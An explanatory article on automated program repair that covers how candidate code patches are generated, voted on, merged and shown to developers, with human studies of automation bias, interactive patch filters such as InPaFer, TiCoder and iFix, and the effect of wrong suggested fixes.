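# Letting a person choose among AI-generated code patches

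## How candidate patches are generated, ranked and handed to a person

Automated program repair uses software tools to fix bugs in other programs. Early tools made small mechanical edits to faulty code until its tests passed, while most current ones ask a large language model to write the fix. Both kinds tend to produce several candidate patches, which are proposed code changes to fix a given bug. The decision point is the step where someone or something chooses which of them, if any, enters the code. Software usually does part of this work by testing the candidates and ranking them by an estimate of how likely each is to be correct or acceptable, and a programmer does the rest. Facebook and Bloomberg have both deployed repair tools in this way, with developers treating the patches as suggestions (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, 2024).

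### One bug and three patches

Math41 is a bug in Apache Commons Math, a Java library of mathematical routines. It belongs to Defects4J, a collection of several hundred real Java bugs that researchers use to compare repair tools. The faulty code computes a weighted variance, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is when some count more than others. A caller can ask for the variance of a slice of a list by giving a starting position (`begin`) and a number of items (`length`). The loop that adds up the weights should include only those in the slice, but it includes every weight in the list, so the answer can be wrong whenever the slice is shorter than the list.

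The bug shows up as a failing test. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code on a fixed input and checks the result, and a project's tests together make up its test suite. Older repair tools pick out suspicious lines, such as those that run often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones, edit them in many ways, and run the suite on each edited version. Programmers usually read the resulting patches as diffs, which mark each removed line with a minus sign and each new line with a plus sign.

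*Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) shows three patches that existing tools generated for the Math41 bug. All three pass the whole test suite. The first is the correct repair, and it changes the loop to run from `begin` to `begin + length`.

The other two patches leave the loop unchanged and alter a special case elsewhere in the code, which correctly sets the variance to zero for a slice of one number (`length == 1`). The second patch changes that condition to `length == 5`, and the third changes it to `(length & 1) == 1`, which is true of every odd length. The failing test evidently uses a slice of five numbers, because both patches send it into the special case, where the program returns zero and the test happens to accept the answer. With the second patch merged, the program would return a variance of zero for any five numbers, and a single number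 would no longer reach the special case written for it. The third patch would make the program return zero for every slice of odd length. No test in the suite catches these errors.

All three patches are therefore plausible, meaning that each passes every test available when the tool makes it. Only the first is correct, because it also makes the program do what it should on untested inputs. Researchers use these terms differently. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) reserve "plausible" for patches that pass but are wrong. They trace the word to Qi and colleagues, and trace "overfitting", the usual research term for a wrong patch that passes, to Smith and colleagues. Eladawy and colleagues call every patch that passes "plausible", and call the wrong ones "deceptive" when a developer receives them as suggestions. The wider sense of "plausible" is more useful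 when a person is choosing a patch, because nobody yet knows which of the passing patches are correct.

After a tool or a programmer chooses a patch, it usually goes to the project as a pull request. A pull request is a proposal, on a code-hosting site such as GitHub, to merge a change into the project's main copy of the code. The site shows the diff, the project's tests typically run again, and a person with permission to merge accepts or rejects the change. If the pull request contained the `length == 5` patch, the tests would pass again and the reviewer would see a one-character edit.

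### Why more than one patch passes

Weak tests are the root of the problem because they let wrong patches pass. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined every edit that two repair tools could make for 69 real defects in large open-source programs. Those edits included no correct patch for 45 of the defects, and at most one for 15 of the other 24. Plausible patches, meaning those that pass the tests, typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one and sometimes by a thousand to one. The ratios were only in the tens for the programming language PHP, whose test suite had ten times as many tests as any other program's in the set. When the tools could make a wider range of edits, they often found correct patches for fewer defects, partly because they reached a wrong patch that passed the tests before they reached a correct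 one.

Bugs with two passing patches also tend to have more. Liang and colleagues pooled the output of 13 repair tools and found 89 bugs with at least two patches, and 71 of these bugs had three or more. They reason that if two different edits pass the tests, the tests are probably weak, and further edits will pass too. The pool included a correct patch for 76 bugs, and 36 of those also had incorrect patches.

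A language model writes code more like a programmer does, so it should not produce a thousand bad patches for each good one. But some of its patches still pass the tests without being correct. Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in Python projects, and from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 issues. A tool gets the issue text and the code, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. Martinez and Franch cite an analysis of such results, which found that plausible but wrong patches had inflated the reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points on average.

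Tools sample many patches because the model's answers vary and more attempts make a correct patch more likely. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) ran one model eight times on each of the 500 bugs. The average run solved 67.7% of the bugs, while 81.6% were solved by at least one run. The eight runs produced an average of 5.59 different patches per bug. *Agentless* (2024), a much-copied early design, makes four guesses at the bug's location and writes ten patches for each guess, 40 in all. Other tools combine patches from several systems. *TestGRAD* (2026), for example, takes candidates from up to six high-scoring repair agents, which are models that run commands and edit files in a loop. A project can merge only one patch per bug, so sampling many helps only if the selection is good.

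### Cutting the pool down

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, divides the work of issue-resolution systems into five phases: preparing the code for search, locating the fault, writing the repair, validating patches and selecting one. The last two phases determine which patches a person sees.

Most systems first run tests on the candidate patches. Regression tests check that behaviour which worked before still works, and a reproduction test checks that the reported bug is gone. Math41 came with a reproduction test, but most bugs do not. Eladawy and colleagues cite a finding that for 90% of industrial defects, no test exposing the bug exists until a human has fixed it. The model therefore has to write one from the bug report. *Agentless* samples 40 such tests, keeps those that fail on the unrepaired code in the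 expected way, and uses the version that occurs most often. This produced a usable-looking test for 213 of 300 bugs. When *Agentless* then applied the developers' actual fix, only 94 of the 213 tests showed the issue as resolved, so more than half would have rejected the correct patch. Jiang and colleagues point out that a test that fails on the unrepaired code may be failing for a reason unrelated to the bug report. The choice of regression tests is no more reliable, since in most systems a model selects them by judgment. Including an irrelevant test can eliminate a good patch, and omitting a relevant one can let a regression through. If every candidate passes, or none does, the tests don't help in choosing between them.

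Majority voting chooses among the surviving patches without further tests. *Agentless* first normalises each patch by parsing the code before and after the change into syntax trees, writing both trees out in a standard layout without comments or documentation strings, and comparing the results. Patches that differ only in spacing or comments become identical, and the largest group wins. This method relies on an assumption stated in *CodeT* (2022), an earlier technique for choosing among generated programs, that wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so two rarely agree by chance. But samples from a single model are not independent. *EGSS* (2026) describes "consensus errors", in which several attempts converge on the same plausible but wrong fix, which voting then favours. Voting can also divide support among correct patches. For example, two correct repairs of the Math41 loop would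 be counted separately if their code differed.

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports this kind of vote splitting in practice. The old voting rule tended to pass over patches that included a test along with the fix, because test code varies more than fix code and split their votes among small groups. The new rule groups patches by the fix alone and, within a group, gives preference to one that includes a test. The builders of TRAE, an agent that scored near the top of SWE-bench Verified, gave up simple voting because, according to Martinez and Franch, they saw results get worse as the number of samples grew.

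Some systems use a language model to read the bug report and the competing diffs, then pick the best patch or score each one. Unlike a vote, this method takes account of what a patch does, and it could in principle flag `length == 5` as an absurd condition for a variance routine. But the judging model has its own weaknesses, and if it also wrote the patches, it can repeat the misreading that produced them (a later section covers the error rates of AI reviewers). One commercial tool, Refact.ai Agent, had a step in which a reasoning model criticised each patch. Martinez and Franch report that its developers removed the step after finding that the agent did better by running tests and acting on the results.

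The fourth approach pits the attempts against one another. In the system of Bahrami and colleagues, each of the eight attempts produces a patch and also its own tests, some meant to expose the bug and some meant to protect nearby behaviour. The selector runs every attempt's tests on every attempt's patch and scores patch *i* as

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(0.3\,B_{ij}+0.7\,R_{ij}\right)$$

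where *K* is the number of attempts, *B* is the share of attempt *j*'s bug-exposing tests that patch *i* passes, and *R* is the same share for the regression tests. Regression tests weigh more because a merged patch that silently breaks working code is the costlier failure. For Math41 the appeal is easy to see: a `length == 5` patch survives a test on five numbers, but a second attempt might have written a test on one number or on three.

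Cross-testing, which runs each patch against tests from other attempts, solved 376 of the 500 bugs by the team's own scoring. Judging each patch only by the tests from its own attempt solved 346, fewer than the 362 solved by taking the first candidate in a size-based order. When an attempt is based on a misunderstanding of the bug, its tests are presumably based on the same misunderstanding. Even with cross-testing, at least two different patches tied for the top score in 304 of 495 cases, and the selector took the shortest.

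A test written in one repair attempt may also not work on a patch from another. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) describes tests that import a function which exists only in the patch from the same attempt. On any code without that function, such a test stops with an import error whether or not the bug is fixed, which would unfairly lower a rival patch's score.

Generated tests can also help a human reviewer. *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment* (2022) groups plausible patches that behave alike on new tests, so that a reviewer can look at one from each group. On 1,910 plausible patches from 25 tools, this cut the number to review by a median of 50%. It can also show the reviewer the inputs on which the groups behave differently. For Math41, an input such as a slice of three widely spaced numbers would expose the third patch at once.

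### Merging candidates

*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) compared several of these methods on a fixed pool of patches that six systems had submitted for the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

| How the final patch was settled | Bugs solved, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Vote among identical patches | 384 |
| Random choice (expected result) | 388 |
| Regression tests, then the vote | 392 |
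| Language model as judge | 396 |
| Patch most similar to the rest | 403 |
| Merging edits that recur across patches | 426 |
| Upper limit: at least one candidate solves the bug | 443 |

The range is narrow partly because of the candidate pool. The systems were strong and most candidates for most bugs were already good, so even a perfect selector could have beaten a random draw by only 55 bugs. Exact voting was also at a disadvantage, since six separate systems seldom write identical patches, whereas 40 samples from one model often do. Even so, the judge was a modest filter, gaining only eight bugs over a random draw.

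The merging method in the table breaks the candidate patches into small edits, keeps those that appear in more than one patch, and builds the final patch from them, without running a test or calling a model. The result may not match any of the candidates. For example, a command in Django, a Python web framework, wiped the user's environment settings when it opened a database shell, and the repair needed matching changes in two places. All six candidates failed. Some made one of the changes and some made the other, and the merged patch contained both and passed. Across this pool and a second one covering other programming languages, eight of the successful merged patches matched no candidate. A looser kind of merging, in which a language model read the candidates and wrote a new patch, solved only 317 bugs. In 96 cases its output was too malformed to apply to the code.

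Merging means the person may be reviewing a patch that no attempt produced or tested as a whole. "Solved" in these comparisons means only that the patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests, so some of the 426 may be plausible but wrong.

### How much the tool decides

Engineers had a scale for dividing work between people and computers long before program repair existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation for remotely operated submersibles. Most people now quote the restatement in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000). At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it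 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 upward it acts without asking, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards.

A tool that showed a developer every plausible patch for Math41 would be at level 2. Grouping the patches and showing one from each group is level 3. Displaying a single patch in an editor, for the developer to copy or ignore, is level 4, and offering a pull request that merges when the developer presses a button is level 5. Most systems in this section aim for a single patch. Martinez and Franch describe the usual last phase as choosing one patch to present to the developer.

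The level of automation at the decision point describes only one part of a tool, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four jobs that a machine can take over (gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting) and observed that each can have its own level. For example, a repair tool may leave the merge entirely to a person after discarding 39 of 40 patches without human review.

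The results of Bahrami and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often showing a developer only one patch hides a correct one. By the benchmark's official count, their system submitted a good patch for 374 of the 500 bugs. In 34 of the remaining cases, one of the eight attempts had solved the bug but the selector chose another. A developer shown only the selected patch could have rejected it but could not have picked the right one. A list would have helped, provided the developer recognised the good patch. In the other 92 cases, none of the eight attempts worked, so a list would only have offered more wrong patches. The best outcome then is abstention, where the tool shows no patch because it predicts that none is good enough. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* describes a production system that selects nothing if no candidate holds a valid fix.

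### Automation bias

Every level relies on the person to check what the tool proposes. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits in the 1990s found that people with an automated aid often check less. In *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka (1996) named this tendency automation bias, in which people treat the aid's output as a substitute for looking carefully themselves. It leads to errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice from the aid, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

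Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was right most of the time. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students with only the gauges caught 97% of those events. Students with the aid also followed its advice when it was wrong and the gauges contradicted it.

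In patch review, merging the `length == 5` patch because the tool ranked it first would be an error of commission. Assuming the patch is correct because the tests pass, and never asking what happens to a slice of one number, would be an error of omission. The comparison with the cockpit is limited because the students could read the correct answer off a gauge, whereas a reviewer must work out what the program should do. A developer may therefore accept a wrong patch because they trust the tool too much or because the bug is hard.

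## Choosing from a list of plausible patches, without tools and with them

### Five patches and no help

Developers who know that a patch may be wrong can still find it hard to pick the right one. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) asked 12 developers to fix two bugs in unfamiliar C programs. All 12 were doctoral students in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had programmed for at least four years. Six were told only which line contained the fault. The other six received five patches for each bug, all of which changed that line and passed the tests, but only one of which was correct. The researchers did not say that the list included a correct patch, and they warned repeatedly that a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong.

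The group with patches submitted roughly as many correct fixes as the group without them, and took about as long to submit the first one. The six people with patches made 12 submissions. Seven of these were supplied patches left unchanged, and most of those seven were wrong. In five of the 12 cases, the person settled on the first patch they picked, without trying another or editing anything.

Having less time may have made people rely more on the list, though the numbers are very small. Four of the six had 40 minutes per bug and wrote half of their eight submissions themselves. The other two, who had 20 to 25 minutes per bug, submitted three supplied patches unchanged and a fourth with one comparison changed.

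In one of the two bugs, the correct patch looked stranger than the wrong ones. PHP's `substr_compare` function compares part of one string with another, up to a limit called `len`. Before comparing, the faulty version makes this check:

```
if (len > s1_len - offset) {
    len = s1_len - offset;
}
```

Here `s1_len - offset` is the number of characters left in the first string. The check therefore shortens the comparison whenever the limit runs past the end of that string, and any extra characters in the second string go unnoticed. For example, a comparison of "abc" with "abcdef" over ten characters stops after three and reports a match. PHP's developers fixed the bug by deleting the check. The correct patch on the list came from Prophet, a repair tool that ranks its patches with a model trained on open-source code. It changed the first line to this:

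```
if ((len > s1_len - offset) && !(1)) {
```

In C, `1` means true and `!` means "not", so the new condition is always false. The program therefore always skips the line inside, which has the same effect as deleting the check.

People probably passed over this patch because a programmer would hardly ever write `!(1)`, so it looks like a mistake. The patch also disables something that resembles a safety check, and a newcomer to the code cannot easily tell that the check is the fault. It is also often sensible to distrust patches that disable code. For the other bug, in the image-reading library libtiff, two of the five patches disabled a whole branch of the code, and both were wrong. Most of the wrong PHP patches looked more like ordinary edits. One added the condition `!(ht == 4)`, and a participant searched the entire file for `ht` to find out what it was.

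Participants spent 21% of their time inspecting patches. For each bug, the researchers measured the time spent on one patch that disabled a branch, which was the correct patch for the PHP bug. These patches received only 3.13% of participants' time. Cambronero and colleagues conclude that people avoided patches that made large changes. But an equal split of the 21% would have given each patch about 4%, so the neglect was milder than the 3.13% suggests, and with six participants it could be chance. The low total for all patches seems more important. Participants spent most of their time on the faulty code, the tests and the bug description, apparently because they wanted to understand the program before they trusted a change to it. They compared patches by putting two files side by side or flipping between them, although many of the patches differed in a single condition.

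The experiment's design put the patches at a disadvantage in some ways. The participants could not use extra debugging tools and did not know the code, whereas someone who maintains PHP might have recognised the right patch at once. The comparison group also knew the exact faulty line, which a fault-finding tool usually can't pinpoint.

Programmers have had similar trouble with lists of code from language models. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) showed 15 programmers five versions of a short Python function, one correct and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5. People who worked from the plain list gave the right answer 40% of the time. On one task, three of these people each chose a different wrong version. One had not run any of the code, and the other two had written tests but never tried an input that exposed the bug. On another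 task, two people relied on an early guess and tested only some of the versions. Participants in *HiLDe* (2025), a study of a different interface for generated code, also struggled to find meaningful differences among five alternatives.

### Filtering with yes-or-no questions

Liang and colleagues suspected that a long list with many wrong patches could still be useful if people had help narrowing it down. They built InPaFer (short for Interactive Patch Filter), a plugin for the Java editor Eclipse. The developer answers small questions about what the code should do, and InPaFer removes the patches that conflict with the answers.

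The plugin prepares the questions in advance, for instance overnight. It applies each candidate patch in turn, runs the failing test and records three kinds of program attribute:

- which methods the patch changes (a method is a named block of code)
- which lines run inside the changed methods
- which values the variables hold when those methods start and finish

InPaFer discards any attribute that doesn't help tell the patches apart. It shows the developer the others as statements to confirm or reject, such as "line 321 should run". Confirming a statement keeps only the patches with that attribute, and rejecting it removes them. After each answer, the plugin updates the list of patches and drops any statements that no longer distinguish the remaining patches. The developer can take the statements in any order, leave some unanswered, or reset all the answers with one click. The process ends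 when the developer picks a patch, writes their own fix, or runs out of statements.

For the Math41 bug, line 321 sets the variance to zero. Two of the wrong patches, the `length == 5` one and the odd-length one, pass the test by sending its numbers to that line. A developer who rejects "line 321 should run" eliminates both patches without reading either. This is probably the method's main attraction, because a person may know what the program should do with a given input long before they can judge a strange-looking edit.

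Liang and colleagues first simulated a user who always answers correctly, on 88 bugs with a median of seven patches each. The filter removed every wrong patch for 42 bugs, some for 25 and none for the other 21. Removing all the wrong patches took a median of 2.2 answers. The researchers checked five of the bugs where wrong patches remained, and in each case the patches behaved identically on the failing test, the only test the plugin observes.

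In a bug called Chart1, for example, the faulty code returns early if a dataset exists, when it should return early if the dataset is missing. The correct patch reverses the condition. A wrong patch replaces the condition with a check on whether a fixed constant is missing, which is never true. The dataset exists in the failing test, so both patches skip the early return and run the same lines. They would behave differently only if the dataset were missing, and InPaFer has no question about that case.

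### Two hundred debugging sessions

Liang and colleagues ran 200 debugging sessions of up to 30 minutes each to test the plugin with people. The main comparison covered 120 of these sessions, in which 30 computer science students each tried to fix four bugs, some with no patches, some with a plain list and some with InPaFer. Two of the bugs had no correct patch on the list, and the students did not know which. The table gives the number of successful repairs out of ten attempts.

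| Bug | Patches on the list | Correct patches | No patches | Plain list | List with InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart9 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Math41 | 48 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Lang14 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Lang22 | 24 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total, out of 40 | | | 24 | 28 | 39 |

Students with InPaFer repaired 62.5% more bugs than students with no patches, and they took 25.3% less time. Compared with students who had the plain list, they repaired 39.3% more bugs in 28% less time. Much of the gain over working without patches comes from Chart9, which only one student in ten could fix unaided. On the other three bugs, InPaFer raised the total number of repairs from 23 to 29, or 26%.

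The effect of the plain list varied widely between bugs. It helped greatly with Chart9, where nearly every candidate changed the faulty code and so showed people where to look. For Math41, fewer students succeeded with the list than without it, even though it contained the correct patch. The wrong patches for that bug changed irrelevant code in many different places.

When every patch was wrong, students with InPaFer still repaired 27% more bugs overall than those with no patches, and used 13% less time. The wrong patches for Lang14 contained pieces of the right answer, and one student said they revealed which library method to use. For Lang22, the patches were meaningless code. Five students with the plain list fixed that bug, compared with ten who had no patches and nine who had InPaFer. The filter seems to have prevented most of the harm from the bad patches, though it did not make them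 useful.

Liang and colleagues think that answering the questions teaches people about the bug. Students mentioned this in 16 of the 40 sessions with InPaFer, and many wrote the final fix themselves. But the plugin also highlights which lines run before and after each patch and links every statement to the code, so the questions may not be the only thing that helped. Four bugs are too few to show how often a list of wrong patches helps or harms.

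The other 80 sessions compared InPaFer with a ranked list of suspicious lines. The 20 participants, eight of them company developers, fixed the bug in 37 of 40 sessions with InPaFer and 27 of 40 with the ranked list. InPaFer saved time only on the two bugs whose faulty lines ranked 13th and 18th. When the faulty line ranked first or second, people found it quickly and had little trouble writing the fix.

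### When the person answers wrongly

A filter that eliminates patches can eliminate the correct one. If a developer wrongly confirms "line 321 should run" for Math41, the filter removes the only correct patch and may leave 47 incorrect ones. The students in Liang and colleagues' study could write their own fix, which limited the damage.

Fakhoury and colleagues studied this risk with TiCoder, a tool that applies the same idea to code from a language model. The model writes some tests as well as several versions of the code. TiCoder then shows the programmer a test and removes the versions that contradict the answer. To choose a test, it runs each one on all the remaining versions and calculates

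$$s(t)=\frac{\min(P_t,F_t)}{\max(P_t,F_t)}$$

where *P* is the number of versions that pass test *t* and *F* is the number that fail it. The score is highest when the test splits the versions in half, because either answer then removes many of them.

The 15 programmers who got 40% right with a plain list also used two versions of this tool. In one, they judged whether a test should pass or fail, and their success rate rose to 84%. In the other, they saw only the input and had to supply the correct output, and their success rate was 64%, not reliably better than with the plain list. Each person saw two tests per task, and correct answers still left three or four of the five versions of the code to choose from. The shorter list can explain only part of the rise to 84%, so the tests probably also made people think about cases they would have missed.

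In one task, people were better at judging a proposed output than at supplying their own. The function had to find the smallest whole number, starting from zero, that was missing from a sorted list. Everyone who saw the input 1, 2, 4, 6 with the output 0 correctly said that the test should pass. When people had to supply the output, half of them wrote 3. That answer eliminated the correct version of the code, so the only right choice left was to say that none of the remaining versions was correct. The researchers note that if the tool had proposed 3 as the output, people might not have caught the error. They recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure, as InPaFer does.

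TiCoder's tests use new inputs, so they could separate the two Chart1 patches that InPaFer cannot. But the person must know the right result for each input, which is easy for a missing number in a short list and much harder for a weighted variance.

### Comparing candidates as they run

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, showed developers what each patch does as the program runs. Their tool, iFix, is an extension for the code editor VS Code. It first sorts the patches by textual similarity into at most five groups and displays one patch from each. The developer can click buttons to see the other patches in a group or exclude the whole group.

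Below the patches, iFix displays tables of values recorded during the failing test. Each row is a variable, a method call or part of a calculation, and the columns give its value in the faulty program and under each displayed patch. Different values in a row have different colours. A real program produces too many values to display, so iFix starts from the variable that the faulty line sets and traces which later values depend on it. It continues through each method that leads back to the test and makes a table for each one. If a line runs many times in a loop, the table shows the first iteration where the values differ.

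Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with a bug in a statistical test from the same library as Math41. The faulty line multiplies the sizes of two samples, `n1 * n2`, and stores the result as a whole number. In the failing test both samples have 1,500 items, so the product is 2,250,000. A later line multiplies it by 3,001, which gives about 6.75 billion. Java's ordinary whole numbers only go up to about 2.1 billion, so the result wraps round to a negative number, and the program then tries to take its square root. The repair tool CURE generated 33 plausible patches for the faulty line, including one that replaced the product with `n1*2*2`.

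In the iFix table, the square root is "not a number" in the faulty program's column and an ordinary number under every patch. The value under the root is negative in the faulty program, although all the numbers used to compute it are positive. A developer who notices this can work out that the value grew too large for its type. They can then identify the correct patch, which fixes the cause by keeping the product as it was and storing it in a type that can hold larger values. The table helps the developer understand the bug well enough to make this choice, but it does not mark any patch as correct.

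Wang and colleagues tested iFix with 28 programmers, 20 of them students and eight from industry. Each worked on three of four bugs, using iFix for one, InPaFer for another and a plain list of patches for the third, and had 20 minutes per bug. All 28 chose a correct patch with iFix, compared with 26 with InPaFer and 20 with the plain list. They took an average of 7.51 minutes with iFix, 11.13 with InPaFer and 11.75 with the plain list. After using iFix, 21 people said they were confident in their choice, compared with ten after InPaFer and seven after the plain list.

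The recordings suggest how people spent their time. With iFix, 27 of the 28 participants never opened the debugger. In the other two conditions, most people noticed the correct patch, then spent an average of 3.4 more minutes comparing it with the rest. Only three people used the button that excludes a group of similar patches. The researchers suspect that the others were afraid of excluding the correct patch. They had reason to be, because in about a quarter of cases a wrong patch represented the group containing the correct one.

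The perfect score calls for some caution. Wang and colleagues asked participants to identify the correct patch, and every list contained one, so participants could reasonably assume there was one to find. They did not have to decide whether to reject the whole list, as two of the four bugs in Liang and colleagues' study required. The result therefore doesn't show how iFix would perform when every patch is wrong.

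### Why the patch generator matters

InPaFer did much worse in Wang and colleagues' study than in its builders' own study. It saved no significant time over the plain list. The four lists averaged about 18 patches, and answering every question removed only around half of them, leaving an average of 8.5 per bug. Both teams used the bug Chart9, so the choice of bugs probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies.

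Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the patches. Liang and colleagues had pooled the output of 13 older tools that edit code in different ways, so a few questions could easily separate the patches. CURE is a single tool that uses a neural network, and many of its patches differ only slightly. A tool that samples one language model many times probably produces lists more like CURE's, so the results with iFix may be the better guide to how a filter would perform today.

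However, CURE dates from 2021, and 45% of its plausible patches for the Defects4J bugs were wrong, compared with 30% for ChatRepair, a later tool based on a language model. When fewer of the plausible patches are wrong, a random choice is more likely to be correct, so an interface has less room to improve on it. People who rarely see a wrong patch may also check less carefully, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), covered in a later section, reports a more recent experiment in which people chose between two patches from language models.

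iFix also cannot display some of the changes that current repair tools make, because it handles only patches that alter one place in the code, and an agent may edit several files to fix one bug. A more basic problem is that both iFix and InPaFer need a failing test to run, which a model would usually have to write. If the model misunderstood the bug, the values on the screen would come from the wrong test, and a clear table of them could make a wrong patch look convincing.

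### How long a list people will read

Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 103 people who work in software, most of them developers, for *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*. Of these, 72% would review no more than five generated patches before losing trust or interest, and another 22% would review up to ten. They also wanted patches quickly: 63% would wait at most an hour, and most of those people did not want to wait more than half an hour. This is understandable, since 82% said they usually fix a bug in two hours or less.

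The repair tools of the time could not meet these demands. Noller and colleagues gave several of them one hour on each of 60 real defects in C programs and looked at the ten highest-ranked patches. When the tools had to find the fault themselves, the best one placed a correct patch in the top ten for just two defects. Prophet, which had generated the patches for the MIT experiment, did so for none. CPR, which was also given the faulty line and a logical rule about correct behaviour, succeeded on eight. Most of the correct patches that reached the top ten were also in the top five, so a longer list would have added few correct ones.

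Wang and colleagues chose their limit of five groups with this survey in mind. Grouping also moved the correct patch up the list. By their count, across 31 bugs, a developer would reach it at an average position of 1.7, compared with 3.5 in CURE's own order. The standard measure for comparing ranking methods, according to *Decided or Open?* (2026), is success@1, the share of bugs for which the first patch shown is correct. It doesn't count a correct patch in second place, although most of the people surveyed would have read that far.

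In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) varied the length of a list directly, though for code translation rather than bug fixing. They asked 32 software engineers at IBM to translate code from Java to Python and gave each either one or five machine translations to work from. Every translation was faulty, and even the best had only two-thirds of its methods right. The engineers still made about half as many errors per line with this help as without it. The number of translations affected how they worked more than the quality of the translations did. They could combine good parts from several versions, which is harder with patches because two sensible edits to the same line may conflict.

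The survey also casts some doubt on whether developers would use a filter at all. When Noller and colleagues asked how people would like to work with a repair tool, 71 of the 103 described very little interaction, such as providing some input at the start and then waiting for a result. Only three imagined answering repeated questions. Yet when asked directly, 58% were willing to judge whether a generated test showed correct behaviour, usually for no more than ten tests. InPaFer needed a median of about two answers in simulation, and TiCoder's users judged two tests per task, so both are well within that limit.

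Most respondents were stating preferences about tools they had never used, since only 15% were familiar with automated program repair. Their answers also date from June 2021, before most programmers had worked with a language model. People may be more patient with a tool that has already given them good patches, or less willing to answer its questions once they expect it to be right.

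## What people do with a single suggested fix that is wrong

Most current repair tools show the developer only one patch, so the developer has nothing to compare it with and must decide whether to use it, change it or start again. In the experiment that tested this most directly, two-thirds of the people who saw a plausible but wrong patch submitted code that passed the tests but was still wrong.

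### Nine bugs, with and without a suggestion

Eladawy and colleagues recruited 40 students from two university software engineering courses. The students had a median of six years' programming experience but less than two years of Java, and none had used a repair tool before. Each student worked on four of nine real bugs from Defects4J, with about 30 minutes for each. Each bug was small and needed a change in only one place, such as adding a missing `return` or deleting an unnecessary assignment. The students had the source code and the project's tests, and they quickly found the faulty method from the failing tests.

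Every student worked once under each of four conditions, in random order: no suggestion, the fix written by the project's own developers, a correct patch from a repair tool, and a plausible but wrong patch from a repair tool. The researchers warned the students that a suggestion might not help and that a bug could remain even when all the tests passed, but did not tell them where a suggestion came from or whether it was correct.

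The tools predate today's language models. Eight of the nine wrong patches came from TBar, which fills in fixed templates for common kinds of repair.

To grade the submissions, the researchers first looked for exact copies of the known patches. They ran the project's tests on the rest, then larger test suites the students had never seen. They judged the last six patches by hand. The table shows how many attempts ended in each way.

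| Suggestion | Correct patch | Plausible but wrong patch | Patch that failed a test | No patch | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

For one bug, the tool's correct patch was identical to the developers' fix, so the nine people who saw it count in both bottom rows. Across those two rows, 93.3% of attempts ended in a correct patch. When the suggestion was wrong, 67.5% of attempts ended in a plausible but incorrect patch.

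Compared with no suggestion, wrong suggestions led to seven fewer correct patches and 21 more plausible but wrong ones. Many of the extra wrong patches seem to have come from people who would otherwise have given up, since the number who submitted nothing fell from 15 to three. A developer who gives up leaves a known bug and a failing test, but a plausible but wrong patch makes the test pass, and the project may then close the bug report and stop looking for a fix.

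### What "14,000%" means

Eladawy and colleagues report that a correct suggestion from a tool increased debugging success by 14,000%. This figure is an odds ratio and is easy to misread.

Odds compare successes with failures. Without a suggestion, 15 attempts succeeded and 25 did not, so the odds of a correct patch were 15/25, or 0.6. With a correct patch from a tool, they were 44/1, or 44. Dividing 44 by 0.6 gives an odds ratio of about 73. The researchers' figure is higher because they used logistic regression, a statistical method that let them allow for differences in skill between students and in difficulty between bugs. The regression produced a coefficient of 4.94 for a correct suggestion. This is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so the ratio itself is

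$$e^{4.94}\approx 140$$

or 14,000%. The paper also describes people with a correct suggestion as about 140 times more likely to submit a correct patch, which cannot be literally true when more than a third succeeded without help. The success rate rose from 37.5% to 97.8%, which is an increase of 2.6 times.

An odds ratio also becomes unstable when almost everyone in a group succeeds. Only one person who received a correct suggestion from the tool failed to submit a correct patch. A second failure would have cut the simple odds ratio from 73 to 36.

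The success rate fell from 37.5% with no suggestion to 20% with a wrong one. The coefficient for wrong suggestions was −1.04, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.35, so the odds of a correct patch were about 65% lower.

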